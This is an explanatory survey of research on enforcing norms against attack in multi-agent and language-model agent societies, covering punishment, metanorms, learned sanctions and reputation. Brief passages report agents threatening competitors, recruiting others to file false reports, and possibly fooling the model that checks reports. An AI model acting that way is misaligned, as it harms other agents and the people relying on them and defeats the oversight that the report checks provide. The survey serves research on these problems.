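The scores measure which agents a mechanism removed, not whether the threat of removal made any agent behave better. An agent that broke a norm at any time in a run counted as a violator, so removing it counted as a success even if the report against it was false. The populations were fixed, so a liar with a ruined reputation could not return under a new name. Ye and Steinhardt add that a sophisticated adversary might learn to fool the model that checks the reports, a possibility their experiments did not test.

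### Leaving the punishment to others

Filing a report in these environments took no resources from the reporter. A delivery robot that has to chase an attacker down a corridor uses up its own battery. Suppose that two peaceful robots keep meeting the same attacker. Punishing it costs the punisher 3 and prevents one later robbery of each robot. A robbery costs the victim 2, the half-share it would otherwise have had. The robot choosing the row then gains:

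| | Other punishes | Other does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Punish** | 1 | −1 |
| **Do not punish** | 2 | 0 |

Each robot gains 1 more by not punishing, whatever the other does, so neither punishes, although both would be better off if both did. This is second-order free-riding, which means obeying a norm while leaving others to punish violators. If each robot had to give up less than 2 to punish, it would do so for its own protection.

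Free-riders never attack anyone, but as they replace punishers, the chance q of catching an attacker falls. Once (q − f)F drops below V/2, attacking becomes worthwhile again.

### Axelrod's norms game

The political scientist Robert Axelrod simulated this process in *An Evolutionary Approach to Norms* (1986). Twenty agents each had four chances per generation to break a norm, or "defect". Defecting earned an agent 3 points and took 1 point from each of the other 19. Each of the others had the same chance of seeing the defection, and that chance varied at random between 0 and 1 from one opportunity to the next. An agent that saw a defection could punish the defector, in which case the defector lost 9 points and the punisher lost 2.

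Each agent inherited two traits, boldness and vengefulness. It defected whenever its boldness was greater than S, and when it saw another agent defect, it punished that agent with a probability equal to its vengefulness. Agents that scored well above average left two copies in the next generation, and those that scored well below average left none. Small random mutations kept introducing new values of both traits.

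If everyone always punishes, a defector expects to lose 19 × S × 9, or 171S, so defecting brings a net gain only when S is below about 1.8 per cent. But punishers lose 2 points each time they punish, and free-riders share any benefit. Only one of Axelrod's five 100-generation runs ended with high vengefulness and low boldness. Two ended with both traits low, and two with high boldness and almost no vengefulness. Axelrod concluded that the norm would usually collapse.

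He then added a metanorm, under which agents that fail to punish violators are themselves punished. If an agent saw a defection and ignored it, each agent that noticed could now punish it, taking away 9 points and again losing 2 points itself. With this addition, the norm against defection became established in all five runs.

Galan and Izquierdo (2005), in *Appearances Can Be Deceiving*, rebuilt the model and ran it 1,000 times for up to a million generations. They also found the norm in place almost every time after 100 generations, but in the long run it usually collapsed. Mahmoud, Griffiths and colleagues (2015), in *Establishing Norms with Metanorms in Distributed Computational Systems*, report that nearly 70 per cent of these runs ended in collapse.

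The norm collapses because it deters almost all defection. When agents are rarely bold, they defect only when the chance of being seen, S, is very small, and anyone who ignores such a defection is also unlikely to be seen. If all the others always punish, an agent that ignores a defection loses an average of 18 × S × 9, or 162S, points, while one that punishes it loses 2. Ignoring it therefore loses fewer points whenever S is below about 1.2 per cent. Agents that ignore defections do slightly better, so vengefulness falls, which also makes metapunishment rarer and ignoring defections even safer. If nobody defects at all, vengefulness has no effect on anyone's score and drifts at random. By the time a bold mutant appears, there may be too few punishers left to stop it.

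Galan and Izquierdo also changed the model's settings one at a time:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Mutation ten times rarer | Norm collapses much sooner |
| Metapunishment and its cost ten times smaller | Norm collapses quickly |
| Three other rules for copying successful agents | Norm collapses more easily |
| Reward for defecting raised from 3 to 10 | Norm holds in almost all runs |

The last result is counterintuitive. It occurs because agents offered a higher reward for defecting still defect when there is a fair chance of being seen. Agents who ignore those defections then get caught too, which keeps vengefulness high. Designers may therefore need to deliberately maintain a norm against attacks that almost never happen. For example, they could stage an occasional attack to check that witnesses still respond.

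Under Axelrod's metanorm, agents punish those who fail to punish violators, even though doing so lowers their own payoff. They do this in his model because a single trait, vengefulness, controls both kinds of punishment. Galan and Izquierdo doubt that the norm could last if the two were separate, since agents could then obey it and avoid the loss from enforcing it. A designer can link the two only in the programs it controls.

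Mahmoud and colleagues explain why punishment rarely recovers after a collapse. If the other 19 agents defect at every opportunity, a lone punisher sees about half of those defections and loses 2 points for each, or 19 points per round. Each defector loses only 4.5 points from being punished. A punisher can survive only if enough others share the punishing, so a designer who wants to restore a collapsed norm should add punishers in a group rather than one at a time.

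Mahmoud and colleagues also object that the model gives agents information they wouldn't have in a real network. To copy a successful agent, others have to know its private boldness and vengefulness, and an agent can be punished for ignoring a defection that its punisher never saw. They propose a new way of copying strategies and a version in which agents use reinforcement learning and need no access to each other's strategies. They also limit metapunishment to agents that saw the original defection.

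This limit makes the model more realistic but weakens the metanorm. If a punisher has to see both the defection and the failure to punish it, and has an independent chance S of seeing each, the chance of metapunishment falls from S to S². If S is 10 per cent, for example, the chance falls to 1 per cent.

### Free and costly sanctions in a land-claiming society

In Axelrod's game, agents gain points by defecting, but there is no land or food to defend. Flentge, Polani and Uthmann (2001), in *Modelling the Emergence of Possession Norms using Memes*, tested costly punishment in a version of Sugarscape, where the resource is sugar. Agents that carried a "possession meme" marked cells as their own and never took sugar from cells that others had marked. Those that also carried a "sanction meme" punished any thief they could see. Agents inherited these memes from their parents and could also copy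 them from neighbours.

Respect for claims helped the population survive because it gave sugar time to grow back. An agent that used 2 units of sugar per step could live off two cells by moving back and forth between them. Where nobody respected claims, populations survived the 2,000 steps only if agents needed no more than 2 units per step, whereas populations that respected claims often survived even when agents needed more. But when agents needed only 2 units per step, the land supported about 150 fewer of them with claims than without, partly because sugar went to waste in cells whose owners weren't there to collect it.

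The researchers then gave half the agents the possession meme and left out sanctions. In the short term, agents that ignored claims ate better and had more children, so respect for claims disappeared in all but two runs. In harsh conditions the whole population then died out, because without claims agents were often too poor to reproduce.

When sanctions took 4 units from a thief and none from the punisher, respect for claims spread and more populations survived. This worked best when agents could see far, because more witnesses punished each theft. When only half as many agents were willing to punish at the start, each punishment had to be about twice as large to have the same effect. Under the earlier condition, a thief responds to the total it expects to lose, whether from one heavy fine or several light ones.

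Fewer populations survived when punishers lost 4 units for each punishment, even though the thief now lost 12. In the run that Flentge and colleagues describe in detail, respect for claims spread at first, but the share of agents willing to punish fell from the start. Once that share was low enough, respect for claims declined too. Weak punishment doesn't explain this. Runs where punishers lost units started with half as many punishers as runs where they didn't, but the penalty was three times as large, so thieves faced a larger expected loss at first.

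When sanctions were free, respect for claims spread faster if poorer agents copied richer ones than if agents copied neighbours regardless of wealth. When sanctions were costly, copying regardless of wealth gave slightly better survival than passing memes only from parent to child, probably because agents were slower to abandon punishment. Copying successful agents helps a norm only if they include the agents that enforce it.

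Flentge and colleagues suggest metanorms or institutions that share the cost of punishment. A shared fund would be expensive only at first, while attacks are common. If a share p of agents attack, others catch a quarter of the attackers, and each punishment costs 3, the cost per agent and contest is p × 0.25 × 3. With 40 per cent of agents attacking, this is 0.3, or a quarter of the 1.2 that agents earn on average. With 1 per cent attacking, it is less than 0.01. Whoever runs the environment can collect contributions automatically, so that agents can't avoid paying.

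### Order through toughness

Punishers might also make up for what they lose by punishing if they gain a reputation and other agents learn not to provoke them. In *Cooperation Via Intimidation*, Patrzyk and Takáč (2017) simulated agents that played a Prisoner's Dilemma and could then fight their partner. The agents differed in strength. They cooperated when they felt weaker than their partner and defected when they felt stronger. The loser of a fight and everyone who watched it came to overestimate the winner's strength, and they told other agents what they knew.

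Some agents never fought, some fought only partners who had defected, some fought only those who had cooperated, and "harassers" fought everyone. Over 2,000 generations, harassers did best in small populations, and in populations of 500 they coexisted with the agents that fought only cooperators. Fighting only defectors came closest to enforcing a norm, but the agents that did so lost out because they didn't fight weak, cooperative partners, and beating those partners was the easiest way to build a reputation for toughness.

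In a run with 50 agents and strong fear of known winners, players feared each other and both cooperated in 75 per cent of games, compared with about 20 per cent when fights created no reputations. In a run with 500 agents, most partners were strangers, and in 59 per cent of games one agent cooperated while the other exploited it. Fights were rare in both runs, so a designer who counted only fights would call the larger society peaceful, even though strong agents regularly took from weak ones, who gave in to avoid a beating.

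This order depends heavily on the assumption that agents cooperate only when they feel weaker, which makes fear the main reason for them to cooperate. The model shows that mutual threats can keep the peace among such agents, but not that other agents need them.

In a second model, bystanders could join fights, with "rangers" siding against defectors and "thugs" siding against cooperators. If rangers cooperated with everyone, thugs always took over. Thugs also took over in populations of 500, where rangers couldn't remember who had defected, and in one such run both players defected in 98 per cent of games. In populations of 50 or 100, rangers could take over if they also refused to cooperate with known defectors. Even under favourable conditions, rangers took over only 65 per cent of the time, and Patrzyk and Takáč could not identify what else decided the outcome.

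Whichever alliance gained a clear majority stayed in power, because nobody dared to oppose it. Group punishment can therefore enforce a norm of robbing others as firmly as a norm against it. A designer who lets agents punish together should make sure that supporters of the non-aggression norm are in the majority from the start and can recognise violators.

### When punishment leads to a feud

Mistaken fines do more harm if they lead to retaliation. Suppose that A wrongly fines B, and that each fine provokes another in retaliation with probability r. The average number of fines, including the first, is then 1/(1 − r), which is 2 if agents retaliate half the time and 10 if they retaliate 90 per cent of the time.

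With a fine of 10 and a 5 per cent chance of a mistake, peaceful agents earn an average of 1.5 per contest if nobody retaliates. If they retaliate half the time, each mistake reduces payoffs by 20 in total, and the average falls to 2 − 0.05 × 20 = 1, below the 1.2 they would earn without a norm. If they retaliate 90 per cent of the time, the average is −3.

Feuds are less likely if a punished agent has no rival to retaliate against. In Ye and Steinhardt's environments, agents only filed reports, and the system carried out the removals. The system could also hide reporters' names from the agents they accused, though it would still need to record them to track false reports. Where agents have to punish each other directly, the rule can forbid retaliation against a sanction and let the punished agent appeal. This works only if agents can tell a sanction from an attack, which a newcomer has to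 learn by watching whom the others punish and for what.

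## Letting agents learn the rule from others' punishment

A robot that arrives at the charging point without the rule in its program can still learn it if the robots already there punish attackers. It has to discover which acts bring punishment and that it does better by avoiding them. To help enforce the rule, it must also learn when to punish others. The other robots may still be learning the same things, so the punishment for an act can change from week to week.

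Suppose a robot learns by trial and error in a mostly peaceful Hawk-Dove population. Sharing earns it 2 and robbing a robot that yields earns it 4, so with a fine of 10, robbing earns less than sharing on average once the others catch more than 20 per cent of robbers. At the start of training they catch almost none, because they have not yet learned to recognise a robber, catch up with it and hit it. The robot therefore learns to rob, and has to unlearn this once the others become good at punishing.

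Luck can also mislead the robot. If the others now catch 30 per cent of robbers, robbery earns only 1 on average, but the robot still has about a one in three chance of getting away with its first three robberies. If it starts with estimates of zero and corrects them by a tenth of the error after each try, three such robberies raise its estimate for robbery to 1.1, while three tries at sharing raise its estimate for sharing to only 0.5. One fine would lower the estimate for robbery to 0.4, but the robot would have to rob a fourth victim to receive it.

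Late punishment causes a different mistake. If the fine arrives after the robot has plugged itself in, the robot may learn to avoid charging. This is an example of the credit-assignment problem, the difficulty of tracing a result to the action that caused it.

Most experiments on learning from punishment concern food taboos, shared work or fishing. They show how agents pick up a rule, but the main ones do not test whether agents can learn a ban on attack.

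### A taboo on a harmless berry

Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2020), in *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*, trained agents to forage on a grid. Berries came in 24 colours and were worth 4 points each. They grew back quickly, so agents had little to compete for. One colour was poisonous, but the poison took effect only after 100 steps. From then on, the agent earned 1 point per berry instead of 4. Each population had 12 learners, 8 of which played in each 1,000-step episode.

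Every agent also had a beam. When one agent hit another with it, the shooter lost 20 points and the target lost 35. When an agent ate a forbidden berry, the environment marked it by changing its colour, which the other agents could see but the marked agent could not. An agent that hit a marked agent received 35 points, for a net gain of 15 after the shooter's usual loss, and the mark disappeared.

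The researchers trained separate populations under three sets of rules. In one, the environment marked nobody. In another, it marked agents that ate the poisonous berry. In the last, it also marked agents that ate one harmless berry, a taboo they call a "silly rule". The agents did not have to work out what counted as a violation, but they had to learn everything else. Köster and colleagues compare this arrangement to medieval Iceland, where a "lawspeaker" declared the rules and private individuals enforced them.

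Hitting an unmarked agent lost the shooter 20 points and hitting a marked one gained 15, so firing gained points on average only if more than 57 per cent of the shooter's targets were marked. Agents first learned to stop hitting unmarked targets. They then became better at hitting marked ones, so the number of punishments rose. They began to avoid forbidden berries only after that, and punishments fell again. Populations without a rule never learned to avoid the poison.

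Adding the harmless taboo doubled the number of forbidden berries, and early in training agents ate more of them and received more punishment. Later they ate fewer forbidden berries than agents in populations with one taboo. They were also better at avoiding the poison throughout training. Some populations with one taboo learned to punish accurately and then relapsed into hitting innocent agents, but none with both taboos did.

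The extra taboo raised the group's total reward only temporarily. Köster and colleagues divided training into ten periods and compared 30 populations with one or both taboos. Those with both earned clearly more in the third and fourth periods, but not at the end. The extra taboo tended to help more when there were more agents or colours, or when the poison took longer to act, though none of these patterns was perfectly regular.

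*Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (2022), the published version of the study, argues that enforcing a rule is a skill and that a second taboo gives agents more practice at it. This fits the order in which the agents learned. But the second taboo also gave them more chances to earn 15 points, so they may have become better punishers because punishing earned them more. Raising the bonus in populations with one taboo would have helped separate these explanations.

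The group lost 20 points overall for each correct punishment and 55 for each mistaken one. Poisoned agents lost 3 points for each berry they ate, so a correct punishment made up for the points it took away only if it prevented the group from eating about seven berries while poisoned. Punishing an agent for eating the harmless berry had no direct benefit.

### Would a pointless rule help to prevent attacks?

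Once most agents obey a ban on attack, attacks become rare, and witnesses get little practice in responding to them. A harmless taboo might solve this problem by giving agents practice in punishing violations that have no victims. For example, a designer could require robots to dim their lamps in the corridor and let any robot fine an offender 0.1.

Agents can also use a trivial rule to learn whether their group still enforces its rules. Köster and colleagues describe an earlier simulation by Dylan Hadfield-Menell, McKane Andrus and Gillian Hadfield, in which groups with silly rules that were easy to follow kept their members better after a shock to confidence in enforcement. Suppose a robot thinks its group is equally likely to punish 80 per cent of violations or only 20 per cent. If it sees three violations and the group punishes all of them, the odds in favour of the higher rate become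 64 to 1. This takes three months if the only violations are monthly attacks, but three days if some robot breaks a rule against bright lamps every day. The inference is sound only if a group that punishes bright lamps also punishes attacks.

The berry results may not carry over to a ban on attack, for two reasons. First, an agent that gave up one colour of berry could still eat 23 others, so it lost almost nothing by obeying the taboo, whereas an agent that gives up robbery in the Hawk-Dove game loses 2 per contest. Second, the rule against poison protected the agent that obeyed it, while a ban on attack protects someone else. A robber therefore still has a reason to break the ban even when it understands why the ban exists.

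The environment also marked offenders and rewarded those who punished them. Attackers usually carry no mark, and agents that punish them usually lose something by doing so. Attackers may also fight back, whereas a robot whose only offence is a bright lamp has no reason to. Practice on a trivial rule is therefore more likely to help agents recognise and report attackers than to confront them.

A designer who tries this should keep the fines small, because they are a pure loss to the group. Dropping the trivial rule late in training would avoid this loss, since the rule had stopped raising the group's reward by then. But agents might start relapsing into hitting innocent ones again.

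### Working out what the group punishes

Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021), in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, let agents discover what counts as a violation. Whenever one agent had another within range of its punishment beam, every agent received a record of what the potential punisher saw and whether it fired. Firing counted as disapproval and not firing as approval.

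Each agent then learned in the following way:

1. It trained a classifier, a neural network that looks at a scene and estimates the probability Ψ that the potential punisher will fire. The classifier's error is −ln Ψ if the punisher fires and −ln(1 − Ψ) if it does not, and training reduces this error. For example, if the punisher fires, an estimate of 90 per cent gives an error of 0.1 and an estimate of 10 per cent gives an error of 2.3.
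2. When the agent fired its own beam, its program consulted the classifier. If Ψ was at least 0.5, the agent received a bonus α. If Ψ was lower, it lost β, which was twice as large as α in the main experiments. Holding fire brought neither.
3. The agent learned by trial and error from the food it ate, the penalties it received from others, and this bonus.
4. After 50 million steps, the classifier stopped learning, but the agent continued to adjust its behaviour.

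The bonus gives agents a reason to punish even when punishing brings them nothing else. Like any built-in reward, it affects only agents whose programs include it.

The researchers tested the design in two games. In the harvest game, 16 agents could replant berry patches in red, green or blue. Each colour grew faster the more of the field it covered, so the group did best by planting a single colour. Half the agents got twice as much reward from red berries as from the other colours, and the other half got twice as much from green. All the agents preferred eating to planting. In the cleaning game, apples grew only if agents concentrated on removing one of two kinds of pollution. In both games, an agent's colour showed what work it had done last, and an agent that had recently eaten turned grey. A hit from the beam froze the target for 25 steps. If the target was hit again within 50 steps,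 it was removed for another 25 and lost 10 points.

In both games, groups with the classifier earned more than groups of ordinary learners, even after subtracting the penalties. In the harvest game, the most common colour covered more than half the field on average.

Both games are about sharing work, but agents can also commit aggression by using the beam to beat a rival to food. With the classifier, agents hit each other about as often in the harvest game and more often in the cleaning game. The groups earned more because agents chose their targets differently. Vinitsky and colleagues suggest that the earliest norm may have been as simple as hitting any agent that might compete for a visible berry. Agents that learn from every use of a weapon can therefore learn to treat robbery as the norm.

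### How a group can settle on a bad norm

In some runs of the harvest game, the group settled on blue berries, although every agent would have preferred red or green. Vinitsky and colleagues describe a "bandwagon" effect, in which agents amplify whatever weak pattern of punishment appears early in training.

Such a pattern can be small because of how the researchers trained the classifier. Agents hold fire far more often than they shoot, so the researchers gave records of shooting and records of holding fire equal total weight. Suppose that untrained robots, firing more or less at random, hit robots that are waiting their turn in 3 per cent of their chances and robbers, which move faster, in 2 per cent. If chances to hit the two are equally common, waiting robots make up 60 per cent of the hits but only about half of the chances that nobody took. The classifier then estimates the probability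 of disapproval at about 55 per cent for a waiting robot and 44 per cent for a robber. From then on, robots earn a bonus for hitting waiting robots and lose reward for hitting robbers.

A designer could prevent this by adding a few robots that already know the rule. If 2 robots in 100 always fire at robbers and never at waiting robots, the overall rates become about 4 per cent for robbers and 2.9 per cent for waiting robots. The classifier then favours the right targets. This calculation assumes the trained robots get as many chances to fire as the others.

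When Vinitsky and colleagues let the classifier keep learning throughout training in the cleaning game, the group's reward rose quickly and then fell. They suggest that the classifier may forget how to judge a behaviour once agents stop doing it, or may learn from accidental hits on agents that are doing useful work. Forgetting would be a serious problem for a ban on attack, because the better the ban works, the fewer examples remain. Ending the classifier's training prevents forgetting, but the agents then can't learn about new forms of attack. A designer could instead store records of old attacks and keep training the classifier on them.

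When agents learned only from the sanctions they observed directly, they still earned more than ordinary learners, but less than they did with public records. The classifier judged each scene from a single image, so it could learn only norms whose violations leave a visible sign. For example, a robot charging alone looks the same whether it waited its turn or switched off its rival. To tell these cases apart, the classifier would need a recording of the preceding moments, or the environment would have to mark attackers.

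### Warnings and disapproval

A warning can teach an agent the rule before it has attacked anyone. *Punish and Voice* (Andrighetto, Brandts and colleagues, 2013) compared punishment, messages about the norm, and the two together in a game where players contribute to a common fund. The combination led to higher and more stable cooperation, both among people and among simulated agents.

*Norm Enforcement with a Soft Touch* compares several kinds of reaction to offenders in a simulated epidemic. Each society had 100 agents, 30 of them infected at the start, and the norm forbade agents with symptoms from visiting public places. The sanction was forced quarantine. A warning told the offender which punishment to expect, while a hint, such as coldness towards the offender, suggested it less directly. Agents gave a warning half the weight of a real sanction and a hint 30 per cent. Other agents in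 the same place could see these reactions and learn from them.

In every society that reacted to violations, agents did so equally often, but the mix differed. Where only sanctions were available, agents used them on 38 per cent of occasions. In the others, they used sanctions on 20 per cent and a softer reaction on 18 per cent. These are the averages over 20 runs:

| Reactions to violations | Infected agents who stayed home | Died | Vaccinated |
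|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 41.0% | 82.4% |
| Sanctions only | 96% | 19.8% | 36.7% |
| Sanctions and warnings | 95% | 20.8% | 35.3% |
| Sanctions and emotions | 95% | 29.1% | 32.7% |
| Sanctions and hints | 99% | 2.1% | 93.6% |

Warnings replaced almost half of the sanctions with little change in obedience. If the same were true of a ban on attack, agents could punish less often and risk fewer feuds.

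The low death rate with hints is less informative about the norm because obedience rose only from about 95 to 99 per cent, while vaccination, which the norm did not require, nearly tripled. Hints also combined information about future punishment with an immediate emotional reward or penalty, while warnings carried only the information, so the advantage of hints may come from the stronger signal rather than their subtlety.

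All messages in this simulation were honest, but competing agents might lie. A robber could tell a newcomer that robots which refuse to give up their place are breaking the rules. Ye and Steinhardt saw a few cases of misaligned agents using messages to threaten competitors or to recruit others to file reports against them. A newcomer should therefore check what others tell it against what they punish.

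Discussion can also change behaviour more than exclusion does. Muralidharan, Kwak and An (2026), in *Behavior is Not Enough*, had 12 language-model agents play a game in groups of four for 20 rounds. Each agent received 10 units per round and chose how much to put into a common fund. The fund grew by 60 per cent and went to the group in equal shares, so an agent got back only 0.4 of each unit it contributed. In some versions agents could discuss their contributions, and in others they rated each other and formed new groups based on the ratings.

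Agents that contributed less than their partners received worse ratings and weaker ties to others, but this only slightly increased their next contribution. Discussion led to a much larger correction, but it did not reliably raise the average contribution, and lowered it for one of the four models. Discussion helped agents agree on a level, which could be low. The only change that raised contributions for all four models was asking agents privately, after each round, what others typically gave and what they ought to give. The agents saw their answers before their next decision. A designer could similarly ask robots before each contest whether an attack would be acceptable, although this experiment contained no attacks.

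### Learning whose rules the group follows

A newcomer sometimes finds several rules, such as one posted by the building's owner and another followed by the largest group of robots. In *Normative Modules*, Sarkar, Blair and colleagues (2024) built a program to help a GPT-4 agent find out which authority the others follow.

The researchers' agent joined a farming community in which chieftains announced at the start of each round which of five crops to harvest. The other agents followed fixed programs and criticised anyone who did not harvest the crop they considered right. The researchers told their agent only to be a good citizen.

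Before the newcomer acts, the module prompts the language model to predict whether the community will criticise the act and whether each chieftain would. The module keeps a weight for each chieftain and shifts weight towards those whose judgments match the community's. In a simple version, every mismatch halves a chieftain's weight, so three mismatches reduce it from 1 to 1/8. The newcomer then favours actions that the chieftains with the most weight would approve of.

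In one experiment, everyone else ignored the only chieftain. With one neighbour, the newcomer often obeyed the chieftain anyway, but with five it almost never did. A GPT-4 agent without the module kept obeying even when the others criticised it. In another experiment, the community followed one of several chieftains. The agent with the module chose that chieftain's crop at least 90 per cent of the time in every setting, while the agent without it often failed to. The researchers ran each setting only three times.

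This experiment is about coordination rather than attack. The agents had no reason to prefer one crop to another, and they lost nothing by criticising others. The newcomer also learned which authority the group follows, whether or not that authority gives good advice. If the group followed a chieftain who ordered robberies and criticised anyone who refused, the module would steer the newcomer towards robbery. A designer can avoid this by making the ban on attack a fixed constraint and leaving only less important rules to be learned.

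### Societies of language-model agents

In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025) studied ten agents that shared a lake and learned a fishing norm together. In each round, every agent decided how hard to fish and whether to punish another agent. It then proposed a policy for the community and voted on the proposals. Agents could see one another's effort and results, but the researchers did not tell them how fishing affected the stock. A run ended when the fish ran out, when an agent starved, or after 50 rounds.

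The researchers gave each agent a personal rule at the start. Altruistic agents might begin with "Preserve the lake for future generations", and selfish ones with "Take as much as you can before others do". Some societies were entirely altruistic or selfish, and others were mixed. Fish grew back at a rate of 0.2 in the harsh lake and 0.6 in the rich one. The researchers tested seven models and ran each combination ten times.

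| Model | Harsh lake | Rich lake |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Lasted longer with altruistic agents | Often lasted all 50 rounds, especially with selfish agents |
| Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o | Lasted longer with altruistic agents | Lasted about 30 rounds whatever the mix |
| Smaller models | Collapsed early whatever the mix | Often lasted longer with selfish agents |

In the rich lake, some altruistic societies of smaller models fished too little and starved. Mixed societies of simple rule-based agents did best there, but mixed societies of language models did not do so consistently. Models differed much more clearly in the rich lake, where DeepSeek-R1 lasted significantly longer than every other model. In the harsh lake, only one pair of models differed significantly.

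Gupta and colleagues then removed parts of the system for three of the models. Without voting or information about others' results, societies lasted 16.2 rounds on average. With only the information they lasted 17.6 rounds, and with only voting they lasted 27.1. Selfish societies with only voting lasted even longer, at 38.2 rounds, perhaps because agents could not see and copy those who did well by overfishing. But voting did not help every model, and GPT-4o societies with only voting lasted just 16.7 rounds.

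These results give little evidence about whether the agents learned from punishment. The researchers changed the strength of punishment only for the rule-based agents, whose cooperation faded faster once punishment stopped. They write that an agent loses something by punishing, but their list of settings puts that loss at zero, so agents may have had no reason to leave punishing to others. The study also covers only overfishing. Agents could not rob each other, although a selfish agent could have used punishment as an attack.

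Language-model agents may also punish the wrong behaviour. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) describes a game in which agents contributed to a common fund and could then pay to punish each other. In some cases, they punished the highest contributors more. A 32-billion-parameter version of the model punished low contributors instead, but the paper reports this only as a secondary observation and draws no firm conclusion about model size.

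A newcomer that learned from agents of the first kind would learn to contribute less. Similarly, a robot that watched others punish peaceful robots would learn to attack. It could avoid this by giving less weight to punishers with a record of false accusations, but only if someone keeps that record and newcomers can read it.

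## Reciprocity and reputation among self-interested agents

Agents that have no rule against harming one another and face no organised punishment may still refrain from attacking if they expect to meet again. A robot that switches off its neighbour tonight could be switched off in return tomorrow. Biologists call this direct reciprocity. In indirect reciprocity, the response comes from third parties who saw the attack or heard about it.

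### When retaliation keeps the peace

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent earns 5 for attacking a peaceful partner, 3 for mutual peace, 1 for mutual attack and 0 for being the victim. Suppose that after each encounter the same two agents meet again with probability w, so that they meet 1/(1 − w) times on average. Neither knows which encounter is the last. If both knew, they would attack in the last one because no retaliation could follow, then in the one before it because keeping the peace would not prevent the final attack, and so on back to the first.

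The harshest response to an attack is to attack in every later encounter. Against a partner that does this, peace earns 3 per encounter, or 3/(1 − w) in total. An agent that attacks earns 5 once and 1 in each later encounter, or 5 + w/(1 − w). Peace earns at least as much when

3/(1 − w) ≥ 5 + w/(1 − w), which gives w ≥ 0.5.

Tit-for-tat is a milder strategy that holds back at first and then copies the partner's last move. Axelrod and Hamilton (1981) analysed it in *The Evolution of Cooperation*, after it had won two computer tournaments that Axelrod organised. An agent can attack a tit-for-tat player, hold back while the player retaliates, and then return to peace. The agent gains 2 in the first encounter and loses 3 in the second, which happens only with probability w. Tit-for-tat therefore deters attacks only when 3w ≥ 2, or w ≥ 2/3.

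The table shows total earnings against a tit-for-tat player. The first two columns of payoffs are the same against a partner that retaliates forever.

| Chance of meeting again | Never attack | Always attack | Attack every other time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 5.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| 0.6 | 7.5 | 6.5 | 7.8 |
| 0.8 | 15.0 | 9.0 | 13.9 |

At 0.6, permanent retaliation keeps the peace and tit-for-tat doesn't.

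A population of attackers is also stable, however high w is, because a lone tit-for-tat player loses its first encounter with each attacker and gains nothing later. Axelrod and Hamilton argued that reciprocators can start in a cluster. If w is 0.8, two tit-for-tat players score 15 each, a tit-for-tat player scores 4 against an attacker, and two attackers score 5 each. Reciprocators therefore do better than the attackers around them once about 9 per cent of their relationships are with each other. A designer who wants reciprocity to spread should place the first few reciprocators where they will meet.

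Retaliation deters attacks less easily in the Hawk-Dove game. With a prize of 4, a robber gains 2 by taking the whole prize instead of sharing it, and loses 2 if it then yields when its victim retaliates. Because the loss comes later and may never come, a single retaliation is never enough to deter the robber. Two retaliations for each attack are enough if 2w + 2w² ≥ 2, which requires w to be at least 0.62. The victim must also be willing to retaliate, and the robber must believe that it will. If the robber fights back, each retaliation earns the victim −3 on average, whereas yielding would earn it 0.

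### Feuds and forgiveness

Tit-for-tat handles mistakes badly. Suppose that robots A and B both play it, and that A's arm slips in the second encounter and hits B's switch. Each robot then copies what the other did last:

| Encounter | A | B | A earns | B earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Holds back | Holds back | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | Attacks by mistake | Holds back | 5 | 0 |
| 3 | Holds back | Attacks | 0 | 5 |
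| 4 | Attacks | Holds back | 5 | 0 |
| 5 | Holds back | Attacks | 0 | 5 |

The robots now average 2.5 each instead of 3, and only another mistake can end the feud. That mistake is as likely to lead to constant mutual attack as to peace. In a very long relationship with rare mistakes, the two spend a quarter of their time at peace, half in an alternating feud and a quarter in mutual attack, for an average of 2.25. Making mistakes rarer makes each phase last longer but doesn't improve this average.

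The same proportions in the Hawk-Dove game give an average payoff of 0.75, which is less than the 1.2 that agents earn with no norm. The alternating feud doesn't lower the pair's average payoff, because the two agents take turns robbing each other, but during periods of mutual attack each agent loses 3 per encounter.

Suppose that each agent forgives an attack, by not retaliating, with probability g. As with feuds over mistaken fines, a feud ends sooner the less often agents retaliate. If g is 25 per cent and the agents keep meeting, one mistake leads to only three retaliations on average. But forgiveness also weakens deterrence. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an attacker gains 2 and loses 3 only if the pair meet again and the victim doesn't forgive. Deterrence therefore requires 3w(1 − g) ≥ 2, so agents can forgive up to 26 per cent of attacks when w is 0.9, but none when w is 2/3.

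An alternative is contrition, in which an agent that attacked by mistake accepts one retaliation without striking back. This ends the feud, and deliberate attackers gain nothing from the rule. But contrition requires the agent to know that it made the mistake. If a faulty camera leads B to retaliate for an attack A never made, A sees an unprovoked attack and has no reason to accept it. Agents that may misread each other therefore need some forgiveness as well.

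### Reputation among strangers

In a large population, two agents may meet only once. *How Populations Cohere* (Nowak and Sigmund, 2007) lists direct and indirect reciprocity among five ways cooperation can evolve. The conditions for both are simple if an agent that holds back gives up a gain of c and spares the other agent a loss of b.

With direct reciprocity, an agent that attacks its partner gains c now but loses b if they meet again, because the partner then attacks it. If they meet again with probability w, the agent does better by holding back when wb > c, or w > c/b. With indirect reciprocity, the next agent that could attack it is a stranger, which does so only if it knows about the earlier attack. If the stranger knows with probability q, holding back is better when q > c/b.

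Reciprocity is better at preventing destructive attacks than theft that destroys nothing, because it works better the more the victim's loss exceeds the attacker's gain. In the Hawk-Dove game, robbing an agent that yields moves 2 units from one agent to the other, so c/b, the attacker's gain divided by the victim's loss, is 1. No reputation system is then good enough if each robbery leads to only one in return. If the robbery also puts the victim out of action at a further loss of 3, c/b falls to 2/5, and it is enough for 40 per cent of strangers to know the robber's record. In the finder-keeper world, where an agent may not be attacked while eating its own food, a successful attacker gains a meal of 20 but uses up 4, for a net gain of 16, while the victim loses 24. As a rough guide, an attacker's next opponent would have to know its record more than two thirds of the time.

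Agents also need a rule for assigning reputations. If every attack earns a bad reputation, an agent that retaliates against a robber gets one too. Other agents may then attack it and get bad reputations themselves. Pacheco, Santos and Chalub (2006), in *Stern-Judging*, simulated the evolution of such rules and found that a simple one, stern-judging, tended to win. Under this rule, an agent earns a good reputation by helping a good agent or refusing to help a bad one, and a bad reputation by doing the reverse. A single correct act therefore restores a lost reputation.

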